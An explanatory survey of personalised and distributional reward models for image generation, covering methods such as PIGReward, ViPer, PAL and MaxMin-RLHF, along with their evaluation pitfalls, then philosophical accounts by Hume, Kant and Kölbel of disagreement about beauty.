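PIGReward puts a user's taste into words. For each past choice, a vision-language model writes reasons the user might have preferred the winning image. A second model uses these reasons to pick criteria for that user, scores two new images on each criterion and adds up the scores. The criteria might include realism and natural light for one user and imaginative storytelling for another.

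The reasons are guesses. During training, the first model also wrote reasons for preferring the losing image, and these served as examples of what to avoid. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence of why somebody made a choice.

Lee and colleagues tested PIGReward on sets of four images, after removing sets that were unlikely to divide people. PIGReward predicted 84.9% of preferences, compared with 67.9% for the best model that had no access to the user's past choices. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 106 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 7 points.

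The advantage was much smaller on Pick-a-Pic, a large public collection of choices by users who wrote their own prompts. PIGReward scored 63.8% there, while the general vision-language model it is built on scored 61.5% when given the same past choices. Lee and colleagues note that Pick-a-Pic was meant to capture general preferences and shows little distinct variation between users, which limits how much personalisation can help.

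The paper also describes using PIGReward to tune prompts and reports that users preferred the results. Those users were the same people who had supplied the benchmark's rankings. The other half of the test used PIGReward to score the results, which makes that half circular.

#### A generator that takes the user as an input

PPD changes the generator rather than the prompt. A vision-language model processes four of a user's past choices, and its internal activations serve as that user's embedding. Dang and colleagues added layers to the image generator Stable Cascade that take in this embedding alongside the prompt. They then trained the generator so that, given a user's embedding, it is more likely to produce the images that user chose and less likely to produce the ones they rejected. One generator can therefore serve all users, and a new user needs to provide only four choices.

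In the first experiment, the three "users" were automatic scorers that rated match to the prompt, aesthetics and general human preference. The tuned generator's outputs scored higher than the original's 61%, 90% and 93% of the time, respectively. This shows that one generator can follow several objectives, but scorers with fixed formulas are far more consistent than people.

The second experiment used real choices from Pick-a-Pic, with GPT-4o judging in place of the users. Given four of a user's past choices, GPT-4o judged which new image that person would prefer. It picked the tuned generator's image 83% of the time for known users and 78% for new ones, although the paper's abstract gives 76%.

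These win rates are hard to interpret because they compare the tuned generator with the original Stable Cascade, which had not been tuned on Pick-a-Pic, so some of the wins must reflect general improvement. Comparing the tuned generator's images for a user's own embedding with its images for another user's embedding would have isolated the effect of personalization.

GPT-4o's reliability as a judge of users' taste is also uncertain. Dang and colleagues found that it matched users' real choices 83% of the time, after they dropped pairs where swapping the images changed its answer. Lee and colleagues also gave GPT-4o users' past choices, taken from Pick-a-Pic, but it predicted their preferences only 47% of the time. Dropping the inconsistent pairs may explain some of the gap, because it probably removed the hardest cases.

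#### Comments on sample images

ViPer asks people to explain what they like and dislike about a few images, in their own words. A vision-language model converts the comments into two lists of attributes, such as "gloomy" or "pastel colours". The system then shifts the prompt's embedding towards the liked attributes and away from the disliked ones:

new prompt = prompt + β × (liked attributes − disliked attributes)

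The user sets β with a slider. At 0 the picture is not personalised at all, and at 1 the effect is strong.

In the main test, 20 people each saw eight pictures for the same prompt, one personalised for them and seven for others. They ranked their own picture first 65.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. If the Bradley-Terry formula is extended to eight options, this corresponds to preferring their own picture to any one of the others about 93% of the time. PAMELA's equivalent figure was 54%.

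The gap doesn't mean that ViPer learned taste far better, because its pictures differ in obvious ways. A person who dislikes gloomy scenes or naive art can reject several at a glance. The participants had also just described their preferences in writing, which may have encouraged them to pick the picture that matched their description. Salehi and colleagues also acknowledge that some people find it hard to say what they like.

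Salehi and colleagues trained the model that reads the comments on 5,000 simulated people. Each had about 50 randomly assigned likes and dislikes, and GPT-4 wrote their comments. Any two could share at most 15% of their combined attributes. Real people share far more, so a system that works well on the simulated population could still have trouble separating two real users with similar tastes. The test with 20 real people is therefore more informative than any test on the simulated ones.

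#### Personal weights

A simpler method scores every image on a few shared qualities and learns how much each quality matters to each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (Hu, 2026) fits these weights to the user's past choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the orange lighthouse scores 2 for vivid colour and 0 for atmosphere, and the grey one scores 0 and 2. If Anna's weights are 0.8 for colour and 0.3 for atmosphere, orange gets 1.6 and grey 0.6, and the formula predicts that she will choose orange 73% of the time. If Ben's weights are the other way round, it predicts that he will choose orange 27% of the time.

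Learning a handful of weights takes much less data than learning a full user embedding. But the method can't learn a preference that the shared qualities don't cover, such as a fondness for one particular lighthouse. Hu reports about 77% accuracy on held-out choices by real Pick-a-Pic users. PAMELA's accuracy was 66%, but the two results aren't comparable because the tests differed. Pick-a-Pic users chose between two pictures for one prompt, and one picture was often better for everyone, while PAMELA's test included many near-ties.

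### Midjourney's taste profiles

Midjourney has offered users personal profiles for several versions of its image model. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile needs 40 ratings to start, becomes fairly stable by about 200 and still improves at 2,000. Users can keep several profiles, or upload a moodboard of images whose look they want to borrow. Someone who likes muted photographs for work and bright cartoons for fun can therefore keep the two styles separate.

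Midjourney made profiles more central in version 7. Digital Watch's *Midjourney's V7 debuts with personalization and improved image quality* reported that users had to rate around 200 images before they could use the new version, and that personalisation was on by default for the first time. Version 8.1 also required an unlocked profile, according to *V8.1 Community Release Notes* from the user guide Prompt FAQs.

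Midjourney version 8.2 lets people rate images from a larger pool. The company's *Version 8.2* promises a much better match to personal taste, especially for people who have rated many images, but gives no figures. General profiles from version 7 still work in version 8.2, according to Midjourney's *Using the Website*.

The company has also changed how it collects judgements. Users once chose between two images at a time, which some found stressful. Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* replaced this with a scrolling list in which users click on images, and describes the new method as faster and more accurate. The list may lose some information, because choosing between two images records which one the user turned down, whereas an image that someone scrolls past may be one they disliked or barely noticed.

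Midjourney probably has more data on individual taste than any of the researchers, so it could settle several open questions. For example, it could show users pictures made with their own profile and pictures made with a stranger's, and measure how often they prefer their own.

### Objections to personalisation

#### Tastes change

A profile records what someone liked when they gave their ratings. In *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that taste changes a great deal over time, but systems built on stored preferences assume it stays the same. They assert this without measuring it. Their own system works from one image the user likes at the moment, and the user can correct the result over several rounds.

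Taste seems stable over short periods, since Leder and colleagues found substantial private taste in ratings made a week apart. But a customer may carry a profile from one model version to the next for years, and these ratings are weak evidence that taste stays stable that long. Researchers could measure how quickly taste changes by fitting a model to a user's early choices and checking how quickly its accuracy falls on later ones.

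Asking for a new example each time avoids the problem but loses some of the benefit of a profile. It is also hard to tell from one image whether a person likes it for its colours, its subject or its mood.

#### Demographic stereotypes

A system that uses age to predict taste could give every older person muted colours, including those who love bright ones. PAMELA takes demographic information about users as input, but this made little difference to its accuracy. Without it, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 70.3% for new users and rose from 73.1% to 73.8% for known ones.

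That result fits the earlier evidence that sex and age explain little of a person's taste. It also weakens the case for collecting such information, or for scorers that treat everyone in a demographic group alike. But Maerten and colleagues suggest that demographics may explain why the version without user embeddings did well on new users. Testing a version with neither user embeddings nor demographics would show whether they are right.

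#### Seeing fewer kinds of picture

Personalisation can make different people's pictures less alike while narrowing the range that any one person sees. Heavy tuning can amplify one person's mild preference, just as it amplifies a narrow majority's. If Anna slightly prefers orange lighthouses to grey ones, a heavily tuned model might show her almost only orange ones.

In PAMELA, Maerten and colleagues tuned the same prompt twice for each of three users to check that the results were consistent. Both runs for the first user ended in a misty forest, and both runs for the third ended in warm, golden afternoon light. This suggests the method is reliable, but a user who wanted several different ideas might find it limiting.

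This narrowing could also reinforce itself. If a profile keeps learning from choices among personalised pictures, it will gain little evidence about styles the user no longer sees. None of these studies followed people for long enough to see whether this happens, or whether they mind. A fair test would compare personalisation with a population-level model, which can also narrow the range, and towards a taste that may not be the user's own. A slider like ViPer's at least lets people reduce the effect.

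#### Privacy

Very few choices may be enough to identify a person. Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of 300 users an embedding came from, using only four of that user's choices. The right person was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing. They did this to show that the embeddings capture differences between users, but the result also means that a profile without a name may not be anonymous.

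These users may have been identifiable by their prompts rather than their taste. The embeddings also included the prompts, and someone who often asks for anime characters or vintage cars is easy to recognise whichever picture they choose. Repeating the test with the same prompts for everyone would separate the effect of taste from that of the prompts.

Ratings that make a person recognisable do not necessarily reveal personal facts. In Higashi's data, face ratings revealed a little about a rater's sex and sexual orientation, but art ratings revealed almost nothing about age or sex. The risk therefore depends partly on what people rate, and a profile built from landscapes should reveal less than one built from portraits.

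In version 6, Midjourney also let users apply someone else's profile by typing its code. This is convenient for a team that wants a common style, but it lets anyone with the code explore that person's taste.

Privacy concerns also limit the research. *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026) uses synthetic profiles for its benchmark because real users' data are unavailable. Synthetic profiles protect people's privacy, but they can only test whether a system recovers invented preferences.

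## Can a model represent a spread of tastes?

A personalised reward model needs information about the viewer. A developer who has none can instead use a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores for a picture rather than a single score. Several such models exist, but the spread doesn't always represent differences in taste. In some recent models, it mostly reflects uncertainty about what the one correct score is.

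### Predicting the full histogram

In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) trained an image-recognition network to predict what share of people would give a photograph each score. They used the contest photographs in AVA, each rated from 1 to 10 by about 200 people, and gave the network ten outputs, one for each score, that add up to 1.

The training error has to take account of the order of the scores. Suppose everyone rates a photograph 9. Predicting that everyone gives it 8 is nearly right, and predicting that everyone gives it 1 is badly wrong. Cross-entropy, the usual error for sorting things into classes, looks only at the probability given to 9, so it treats both predictions alike. Talebi and Milanfar used the earth mover's distance instead, which grows with how far the ratings would have to move to turn one histogram into the other:

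distance = √[(1/10) × sum over k of (P(k) − Q(k))²]

Here P(k) is the actual share of ratings at or below k, and Q(k) is the predicted share. If the prediction is 8, the two differ only at k = 8 and the distance is √0.1, or 0.32. If the prediction is 1, they differ at eight values of k and the distance is 0.89.

The best version of NIMA predicted average ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, but its predicted standard deviations correlated with the real ones at only 0.23. Its predicted histograms were still close to the real ones, since ratings would have to move only half a point on average to turn a predicted histogram into the real one. But most AVA histograms are roughly bell-shaped, so a network can get close by predicting the average and giving every photograph a typical spread. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict which photographs people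 disagree about.

*Predicting Aesthetic Score Distribution through Cumulative Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2017) describes a similar network that corrects for unreliable ratings using kurtosis, a measure of a histogram's shape. Kurtosis is lowest when half the raters give the bottom score and half give the top, so a correction that gave less weight to photographs with low kurtosis would discount the most divisive ones.

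Later work has asked general language models to predict the histogram. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) prompts the model to imagine about 13 people with no training in art and predict the share who would choose each of seven scores. But a predicted histogram is useful only if developers keep it. In *Learned Perceptual Image Enhancement* (2017), Talebi and Milanfar reduced NIMA's output to its average, which discards the spread.

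### A mean and a spread for each picture

Most preference datasets contain comparisons rather than ratings, so they have no histogram to copy. HPSv3 instead gives each picture a mean score μ and a spread σ. Ma and colleagues treat the score r as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with that mean and spread. The predicted chance that one picture beats another is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over all possible draws:

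P(1 beats 2) = average of 1/(1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

A larger spread moves the prediction towards 50%. If the means are 3 apart and neither picture has any spread, the better one wins 95% of the time. If both have a spread of 3, it wins about 74% of the time, nearly the same as the 73% for two pictures with no spread and means 1 apart. So the votes on a single pair can't show whether the pictures are close in quality or one of them is divisive. Telling these apart requires comparing the pictures with many others. A divisive picture would beat some much better ones and lose to some much worse ones.

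Adding the spread, σ, raised HPSv3's accuracy from 76.3% to 76.9% on its own test pairs and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's. The spread may help with training, but these gains don't show that σ is larger for pictures people disagree about.

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning specifically to detect hidden context, such as differences between raters. One version also uses a mean and a spread:

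P(1 beats 2) = Φ((μ1 − μ2)/√(σ1² + σ2²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The other version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. The chance that one picture beats another is then the chance that a score drawn for the first exceeds a score drawn for the second, with ties counted as half.

The categorical version can represent opposing camps. In the earlier example of a hundred people rating three pictures, sixty give A a 9 and B a 1, forty do the reverse, and everyone gives C a 6. If the model gives A a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 1, reverses these for B, and gives C a 6 with certainty, it predicts that A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each 60% of the time. All three predictions are correct, and no set of single scores could produce them all.

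A single Gaussian can't describe raters who split into two camps. Suppose half the raters give a picture 7 and half give it 3, so the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. Another picture leaves everyone unsure, and its ratings form one broad hump with the same mean and standard deviation. A histogram would show the difference, but both pictures get the same Gaussian, which peaks at 5, a rating that nobody gave the first picture.

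### Disagreement, inconsistency and model uncertainty

Even a perfect histogram of ratings can't show whether people disagree with one another or rate inconsistently. To tell, researchers need the same people to rate the picture again. A model may also predict a wide spread because its training data included few similar pictures. More training data reduces this uncertainty but not a person's inconsistency, which researchers can average out by asking the same person several times. Disagreement between people remains after both steps.

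NIMA's histograms mix disagreement between raters with inconsistency within each rater, because the AVA dataset doesn't separate the two. Distributional preference learning mixes them too, because hidden context includes a rater's lapses as well as their identity. Siththaranjan and colleagues do exclude uncertainty caused by limited data, and they note that the predicted spread may remain even with unlimited comparisons.

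They also propose a measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains:

r² = V(mean scores) / [V(mean scores) + average V(scores for the same output)]

where V is variance. A low value means that much of the variation comes from something the model can't see. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot replies, half of which raters had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. With a mean and spread, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. The method thus detected a conflict that the researchers knew was there. But the conflict was between two sets of instructions, which is probably cleaner than a difference in taste.

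Ma and colleagues introduced HPSv3's σ for a different purpose, to handle uncertain or mistaken labels. They trained mostly on pairs with near-unanimous votes, which contain few of the unexpected wins and losses that would reveal a divisive picture. The choices by individual Midjourney users may add some real disagreement, but Ma and colleagues didn't test whether σ reflects it. The successor, *HPSv3++*, makes the score depend on how capable the generator is and how far its tuning has gone, but not on the viewer.

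*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that visual preference is subjective and better described by a distribution than by one number. Its reward model, built at Alibaba, scores pictures from 1 to 5 on prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. A large teacher model reasons in writing before it assigns a probability to each score. A smaller student model then learns to reproduce those probabilities without the written reasoning.

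The probabilities mostly represent the model's uncertainty. Jin and colleagues say the probabilities are not an observed distribution of annotators' scores, because most training pictures have only one score. A single score per picture could still teach a model about disagreement if similar pictures received high scores from some people and low scores from others. But Z-Reward's annotators had 15 to 20 example pictures for each score level to keep their standards consistent, and the team used data only from annotators whose audited accuracy was high enough. Both steps reduce the effect of personal taste on the scores, as well as error.

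The distribution also matters little once training is over, because the generator is tuned on its average. Its main benefit is precision, since the average can distinguish 3.8 from 4.2, while a model that writes its score as a whole number might turn both into 4. The student agreed with people's preferences on 88.6% of test pairs, and people clearly preferred the pictures from a generator tuned with it. Neither result shows that the student can identify a picture that some people love and others hate.

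### Mixing several prototypes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, represent disagreement as differences between people. They build on the psychologist Coombs's idea that each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closer to it. PAL learns a few prototypes of taste, each of which turns a prompt into an ideal point. Each user's ideal is a weighted mixture of these:

ideal for user i = w1 × prototype 1 + w2 × prototype 2 + … + wK × prototype K

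The weights are never negative and add up to 1. PAL scores a picture by how well its features match this ideal. The larger the gap between two pictures' scores, the more likely the user is to pick the higher-scoring one. The weights work like Hu's personal weights, but they apply to prototypes of taste instead of qualities such as vivid colour.

PAL learns the prototypes and the weights together from people's choices, so nobody has to define the groups in advance. For a new user, it keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. The weights across all users describe the population's spread of tastes.

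To test PAL on pictures, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to images from Pick-a-Pic and made two groups of simulated users prefer different filters. In the most strongly filtered version, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with one shared taste. This shows that PAL can recover two groups that clearly exist.

On the original Pick-a-Pic choices, PAL did about as well as PickScore, which takes much more compute to train. PAL scored 71.1% to PickScore's 71.9% on one test set and 70.0% to 68.0% on another. But having several prototypes doesn't explain these results, because Chen and colleagues found that a single prototype was enough to beat the best earlier models. On a dataset of text summaries, going from one prototype to five raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%.

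Chen and colleagues blame the data. Among 12,487 Pick-a-Pic training pairs labelled by different users, the users disagreed on only 701 (94.4% agreement). They suspect that strict instructions to raters removed the differences. However, these pairs are probably unusual. If users agreed this often on all pairs, one user's choice would predict another's far better than any reward model does. The validation and test sets contain another 2,714 such pairs with no disagreements, although about 150 would be expected at the training set's rate. This is more likely to result from how the sets were put together than from perfect agreement.

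### From a predicted spread to pictures

If a generator has learned that 60% of people want A and 40% want B, whether it should produce them in those proportions depends on how many pictures the user sees. The table uses the same hundred people and assumes that they pick their favourite when they see four pictures.

| What the generator shows | Average for the 60 | Average for the 40 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
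| A every time | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| C every time | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| One random picture, A or B at 60:40 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 5.16 |
| Four random pictures at 60:40 | 8.80 | 7.96 | 8.46 |
| Four random pictures at 50:50 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Two of A and two of B | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Matching the population gives the worst result in the table when the model makes one picture, and a good but not the best result when it makes four. At 60:40, there is a 13% chance (0.6⁴) that all four pictures are A, which leaves the smaller group with nothing it likes. Even odds cut that risk to 6%, though the larger group does slightly worse. Deliberately including both A and B in the set removes the risk.

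When pictures are drawn at random, the best odds of A against B are 100:0 for one picture, 60:40 for a set of two, about 53:47 for four, and closer to even for larger sets. Matching the population's proportions is therefore best only for sets of two, which makes it a poor general rule for pleasing people, though it is still a reasonable way to represent a population.

Showing more pictures helps little if the generator is heavily tuned. If it produces A 98.3% of the time, as in the earlier calculation with b = 0.1, showing four pictures gives an overall average of only 6.0.

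The calculation treats every A as equally good. In practice, a user who likes orange lighthouses will prefer some to others, so a second orange one is worth something. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, worked out the best mix for large sets from which a user takes only the best few items. It depends on how much items of the same type vary in value:

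- If the values come from a short fixed list, such as good or bad, the best mix is 50:50.
- If they are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, it is about 55:45.
- If they follow an exponential curve, with a few much better than the rest, it is 60:40.
- If extremely good items turn up often enough, the best mix favours the majority even more than 60:40.

When the user will choose among the pictures, it is worth showing more of one type if the next might be far better than the last. If the user will use every item, Peng and colleagues find that the set with the highest total value contains only the type the majority prefers. The first case usually applies to an image service that shows a grid, because people tend to keep one picture.

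Choosing a good set also requires knowing which pictures appeal to the same people. In the example, everyone loves exactly one of A and B, so showing both gives an average of 9. If 60% still love A and 40% still love B, but loving one is independent of loving the other, then 24% love neither and the average falls to 7.08. Each picture's histogram is the same in both cases, and so are the votes if people with no preference choose at random. A mixture like PAL's can distinguish the cases because it links each person's choices.

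When there is room for only one picture, a developer can use the predicted spread to avoid bad outcomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with chatbot replies by scoring each reply near the bottom of its predicted range instead of at the average. With this scoring, the categorical version of their reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on 13% of prompts designed to provoke harm, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. The same rule would select C from the three pictures, because A and B each have a large chance of being rated 1. The rule is sensible for a hospital mural, but using it everywhere would penalise any picture that some people dislike, however much others love it. For a grid, it makes more sense to score each picture near the top of its range and then choose pictures that please different people.

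### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tune a model for whichever group it currently serves worst. The objective is to make the following as large as possible:

lowest average reward of any group − β × KL(tuned model, original model)

The method groups raters by their choices. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its raters' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

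The experiments used language models, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's. The fairest baseline for max-min tuning is a single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups, since Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split in their own training data. Across three pairs of groups, max-min tuning raised the win rate by about 1 to 8 points for whichever group the single model served worse, and neither group's win rate fell. The test had only 50 prompts, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

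When one output can satisfy everyone, protecting a minority takes little away from the majority. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. Tastes in pictures may conflict more directly. With A, B and C, the max-min rule chooses the compromise, C. Here C also has the highest average, but the rule would choose it even if it didn't. Suppose 99 people rate A at 9, one person rates it at 1, and everyone rates C at 2. If that one person counts as a group, the rule chooses C over A, which is 7 points worse for each of the 99 people and 1 point better for the other person.

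The rule also compares rewards between groups, but the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores within each group. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group appears worst off. Developers therefore need a common reference point, such as how much each group likes the untuned generator's pictures. *MPO* (2025) points out that max-min tuning also needs several reward models and can make training unstable.

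A varied grid avoids much of the conflict. If it shows two images of type A and two of type B, each group gets images it rates a 9, and neither has to compromise.

### Scoring these models and collecting their data

A model's accuracy at predicting the preferred picture is weak evidence that its predicted spread is right. Jin and colleagues collected several scores for each test picture, but they discarded the highest and lowest before combining the rest, and they evaluated only the model's average score. A model that predicted the wrong spread for every picture could do equally well on those tests.

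In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied comparisons of chatbot replies and found that standard reward models favoured one reply about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every individual vote. They then scored distributional models on predicting which reply people prefer and on identifying the pairs that divide them. On the second task, the distributional models' area under the ROC curve was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models. Image researchers could run the same test on any dataset that keeps individual votes.

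*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a test for a set of reward models that together represent a population. For every pair of outputs, the share of reward models that prefer one should match the share of people who do. On the three pictures, a set of five reward models would pass if three ranked them ACB and two ranked them BCA. A set with the rankings ACB, ABC, CAB, BAC and CBA would also pass, although two of its models rank C first and no model in the other set does. Matching the votes on each pair is necessary, but it doesn't prove that a set of models has found the right groups.

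A stricter test is to predict each person's held-out choices and compare the results with a simpler model's. PAL should outperform its single-prototype version, especially on pairs where users disagree. A histogram model should outperform one that predicts the same averages but gives every picture the same spread.

These tests need more ratings than most datasets provide. For roughly bell-shaped ratings, a standard deviation estimated from 13 people is typically off by about 20%, compared with 5% for 200 people. A good model can therefore score badly when the spread is measured on a small panel. Mixtures can be fitted with fewer people per picture, but they require more choices from each person. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that PAL with several prototypes could do worse than a single shared taste when it had too few choices from each user.

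Developers also need to keep the data that shows where raters disagree. The original release of HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, left out the examples with the most disagreement and combined the votes on the rest. The researchers could study the disagreement only because the dataset's creators still had the individual annotations and helped release them.

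## Can both sides of a dispute about beauty be right?

Measuring how far tastes differ doesn't show whether anyone's taste is mistaken. Suppose two people leave a cinema, and one calls the film beautiful and the other calls it dull. They may well argue about it all the way home, reminding each other of particular scenes, even though most people would say that there is no disputing about taste. Both probably also trust some critics more than others.

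Philosophers have long tried to explain how people can hold both attitudes. Most accounts allow that two people can disagree about beauty without either being careless, but the accounts differ over whether one person must still be wrong. In surveys, most people say neither has to be wrong, though their answers depend on how researchers word the question.

### Hume's true judges

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) describes two attitudes to disputes about beauty. One is that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different feelings about the same object can all be right. The other is that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who called a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume observes that people believe all tastes are equal when two works are close in merit, but forget this when one is much better.

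Hume's solution is that human nature disposes people to take pleasure in certain qualities of objects, even though beauty itself isn't a quality of objects, and that some people detect those qualities better than others. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

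Hume calls this ability delicacy. He says a true judge also needs good sense, practice in the art, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. A person who lacks practice gives a confused verdict, and one who has compared few works admires superficial effects. Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of judges with all five qualities.

Hume's standard still leaves some disputes open, because he allows two blameless sources of difference, people's temperaments and the customs of their time and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One person prefers comedy and another tragedy, and no standard can decide between them. So in Hume's view, two people who disagree about whether Ovid or Tacitus is better can both be right, but someone who ranks Ogilby as Milton's equal is wrong.

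The main objection to Hume's standard of taste is that it seems circular. If true judges are the people who admire the best works, we can't identify them without already knowing which works are best. Hume raises this problem himself and replies that whether someone has practice, good sense and a mind free of prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence.

That reply is more convincing for practice than for delicacy. The key proved that the two men could taste leather and iron, which leaves open whether wine is worse for tasting of them. Even if we find the true judges, they may disagree. Specker and colleagues found no consistent sign that art history students agree with one another more than other students do, though students are hardly Hume's ideal critics. And if temperament and age can affect anyone's taste without that person being at fault, they can affect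 a true judge's too.

### Kant's demand for agreement

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), separates the beautiful from the merely agreeable. A person who enjoys a sweet wine can happily add that it is agreeable "to me", but someone who calls a flower beautiful claims everyone's agreement, Kant writes, "just as if it were objective". This is a demand that others ought to agree rather than a prediction that they will, since the speaker may know that many people will disagree.

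Yet nobody can prove that the flower is beautiful, because no rule states which features make a thing beautiful. Other people's votes can't settle the matter either. Kant gives the example of a young poet who remains convinced that his poem is beautiful although the public and his friends dislike it. He may change his mind later, when practice has sharpened his judgement, but he has to reach the new judgement himself.

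Kant justifies this demand by arguing that pleasure in beauty comes from a free play between imagination and understanding, not from personal desires or interests. Everyone has both abilities, because everyone needs them to know anything. If I have set my own interests aside, my pleasure depends only on what I share with other people, so they should be able to feel it too.

Critics object that people can share a faculty and still respond to different things. Nearly everyone has a sense of humour, but people laugh at different jokes. Kant could reply that disagreement doesn't refute a demand for agreement, any more than theft refutes the demand not to steal. But he would then have to explain why someone ought to respond to the flower when it doesn't engage their imagination and understanding, and merely having those faculties doesn't explain this.

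### Why faultless disagreement looks impossible

Recent philosophers have asked a narrower question, about whether the idea that both sides are right is even consistent. A faultless disagreement is one in which neither side has made a mistake. Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), gives the example of Olivia, who believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity, who believes that he isn't. Both know the work of both artists well and have thought about it carefully. Kölbel thinks most people would say that neither is mistaken, but this conflicts with other things most people accept:

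- Olivia and Felicity disagree, because one believes exactly what the other denies.
- Neither has made a mistake.
- It is true that Matisse is better if, and only if, Matisse is better.
- It is a mistake to believe something that isn't true.

Suppose Matisse is better. Then Felicity's belief isn't true, so she has made a mistake. But we assumed that neither woman had, so Matisse can't be better. In that case Olivia's belief isn't true, so she has made a mistake, which again contradicts the assumption. We therefore have to reject at least one of the four statements.

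This version of the argument, which Kölbel credits to the philosopher Crispin Wright, doesn't assume that Matisse either is or isn't better. Declining to say that the question has an answer is therefore no escape. The main replies interpret Olivia's judgement in different ways:

| Reply | What Olivia's judgement amounts to | What the reply gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | A belief that Matisse ranks higher by her own taste | A real contradiction between her belief and Felicity's |
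| Relativism | A belief that Matisse is better, true relative to her taste and untrue relative to Felicity's | A single truth for everyone |
| Expressivism | An attitude in favour of Matisse | The idea that judgements of taste state facts |
| Realism | A belief that Matisse is better, true or untrue for everyone | The idea that neither woman is mistaken |

#### Contextualism

If Olivia is talking about her taste and Felicity about hers, both can be right. Kölbel objects that this changes the subject. Suppose that on Monday Olivia believes both that Matisse is better and that she prefers him. She spends Tuesday looking at paintings, and by Wednesday has changed her mind. She will want to say that on Monday she was wrong about who was better but right about which artist she preferred. She couldn't say that if the two beliefs had the same content.

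A contextualist can still explain why the two women argue. If they share a living room with space for one print, their preferences conflict even though their beliefs don't. This explanation works less well for people who argue about a film they will never see again.

#### Relativism

Kölbel proposes changing the rule about mistakes, so that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true from one's own perspective. Olivia and Felicity have different perspectives, so they can contradict each other while both obey the rule. He compares this to tense, where "It is raining" can be true at noon and false an hour later without any change in the sentence's content.

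John MacFarlane, another relativist, holds that the truth of a belief depends on the taste of whoever is assessing it. On Wednesday Olivia assesses her Monday belief by her Wednesday taste, so she can properly call it false. But she and Felicity must also call each other's beliefs false whenever their tastes differ. Their disagreement is then faultless only in the sense that each has judged correctly by her own taste.

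Relativists also have to explain why anyone would bother to argue. People normally argue because they assume one side has missed something. Kölbel accepts that this assumption is useful, since it leads people to pool their reasons, but he thinks a sensible language would apply it only to some topics. Two people who count different numbers of chairs in a room should count again, while two people who disagree about chocolate ice cream needn't do anything. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* goes further, arguing that a relativist's faultless disagreements never require either side to reconsider. That seems right for ice cream but less so for films, because people sometimes rewatch a film after hearing that a friend loved it.

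#### Expressivism

For an expressivist, Olivia's judgement expresses an attitude, as applause does, more than it reports a fact. People who argue about a painting are then trying to change each other's attitudes, often by pointing out features that might help the other person see it differently. This describes fairly accurately how people talk about art.

Kölbel replies that expressivists face a dilemma. A. J. Ayer held that such judgements have no logical relations to one another. If Ayer is right, Olivia and Felicity feel differently but don't contradict each other, so they don't disagree. Simon Blackburn and other later expressivists let these judgements enter into ordinary reasoning. Kölbel argues that they should then accept that if Matisse isn't better, it is a mistake to judge that he is, and the same contradiction follows without any mention of truth.

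An expressivist might reply that calling Felicity's judgement a mistake only expresses Olivia's taste again. That is consistent, but it means that nobody with a view about Matisse can sincerely say that both women are right, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

#### Realism

A realist accepts the argument and concludes that Olivia or Felicity is wrong. Realists soften this conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of fault. Wright's *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) separates faults in how a person reached a belief from the fault of believing something untrue. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, argues that two people can disagree without either being at fault in how they reached their belief, even though one of them believes something untrue. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues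 that the kind of faultless disagreement found in matters of taste is compatible with realism.

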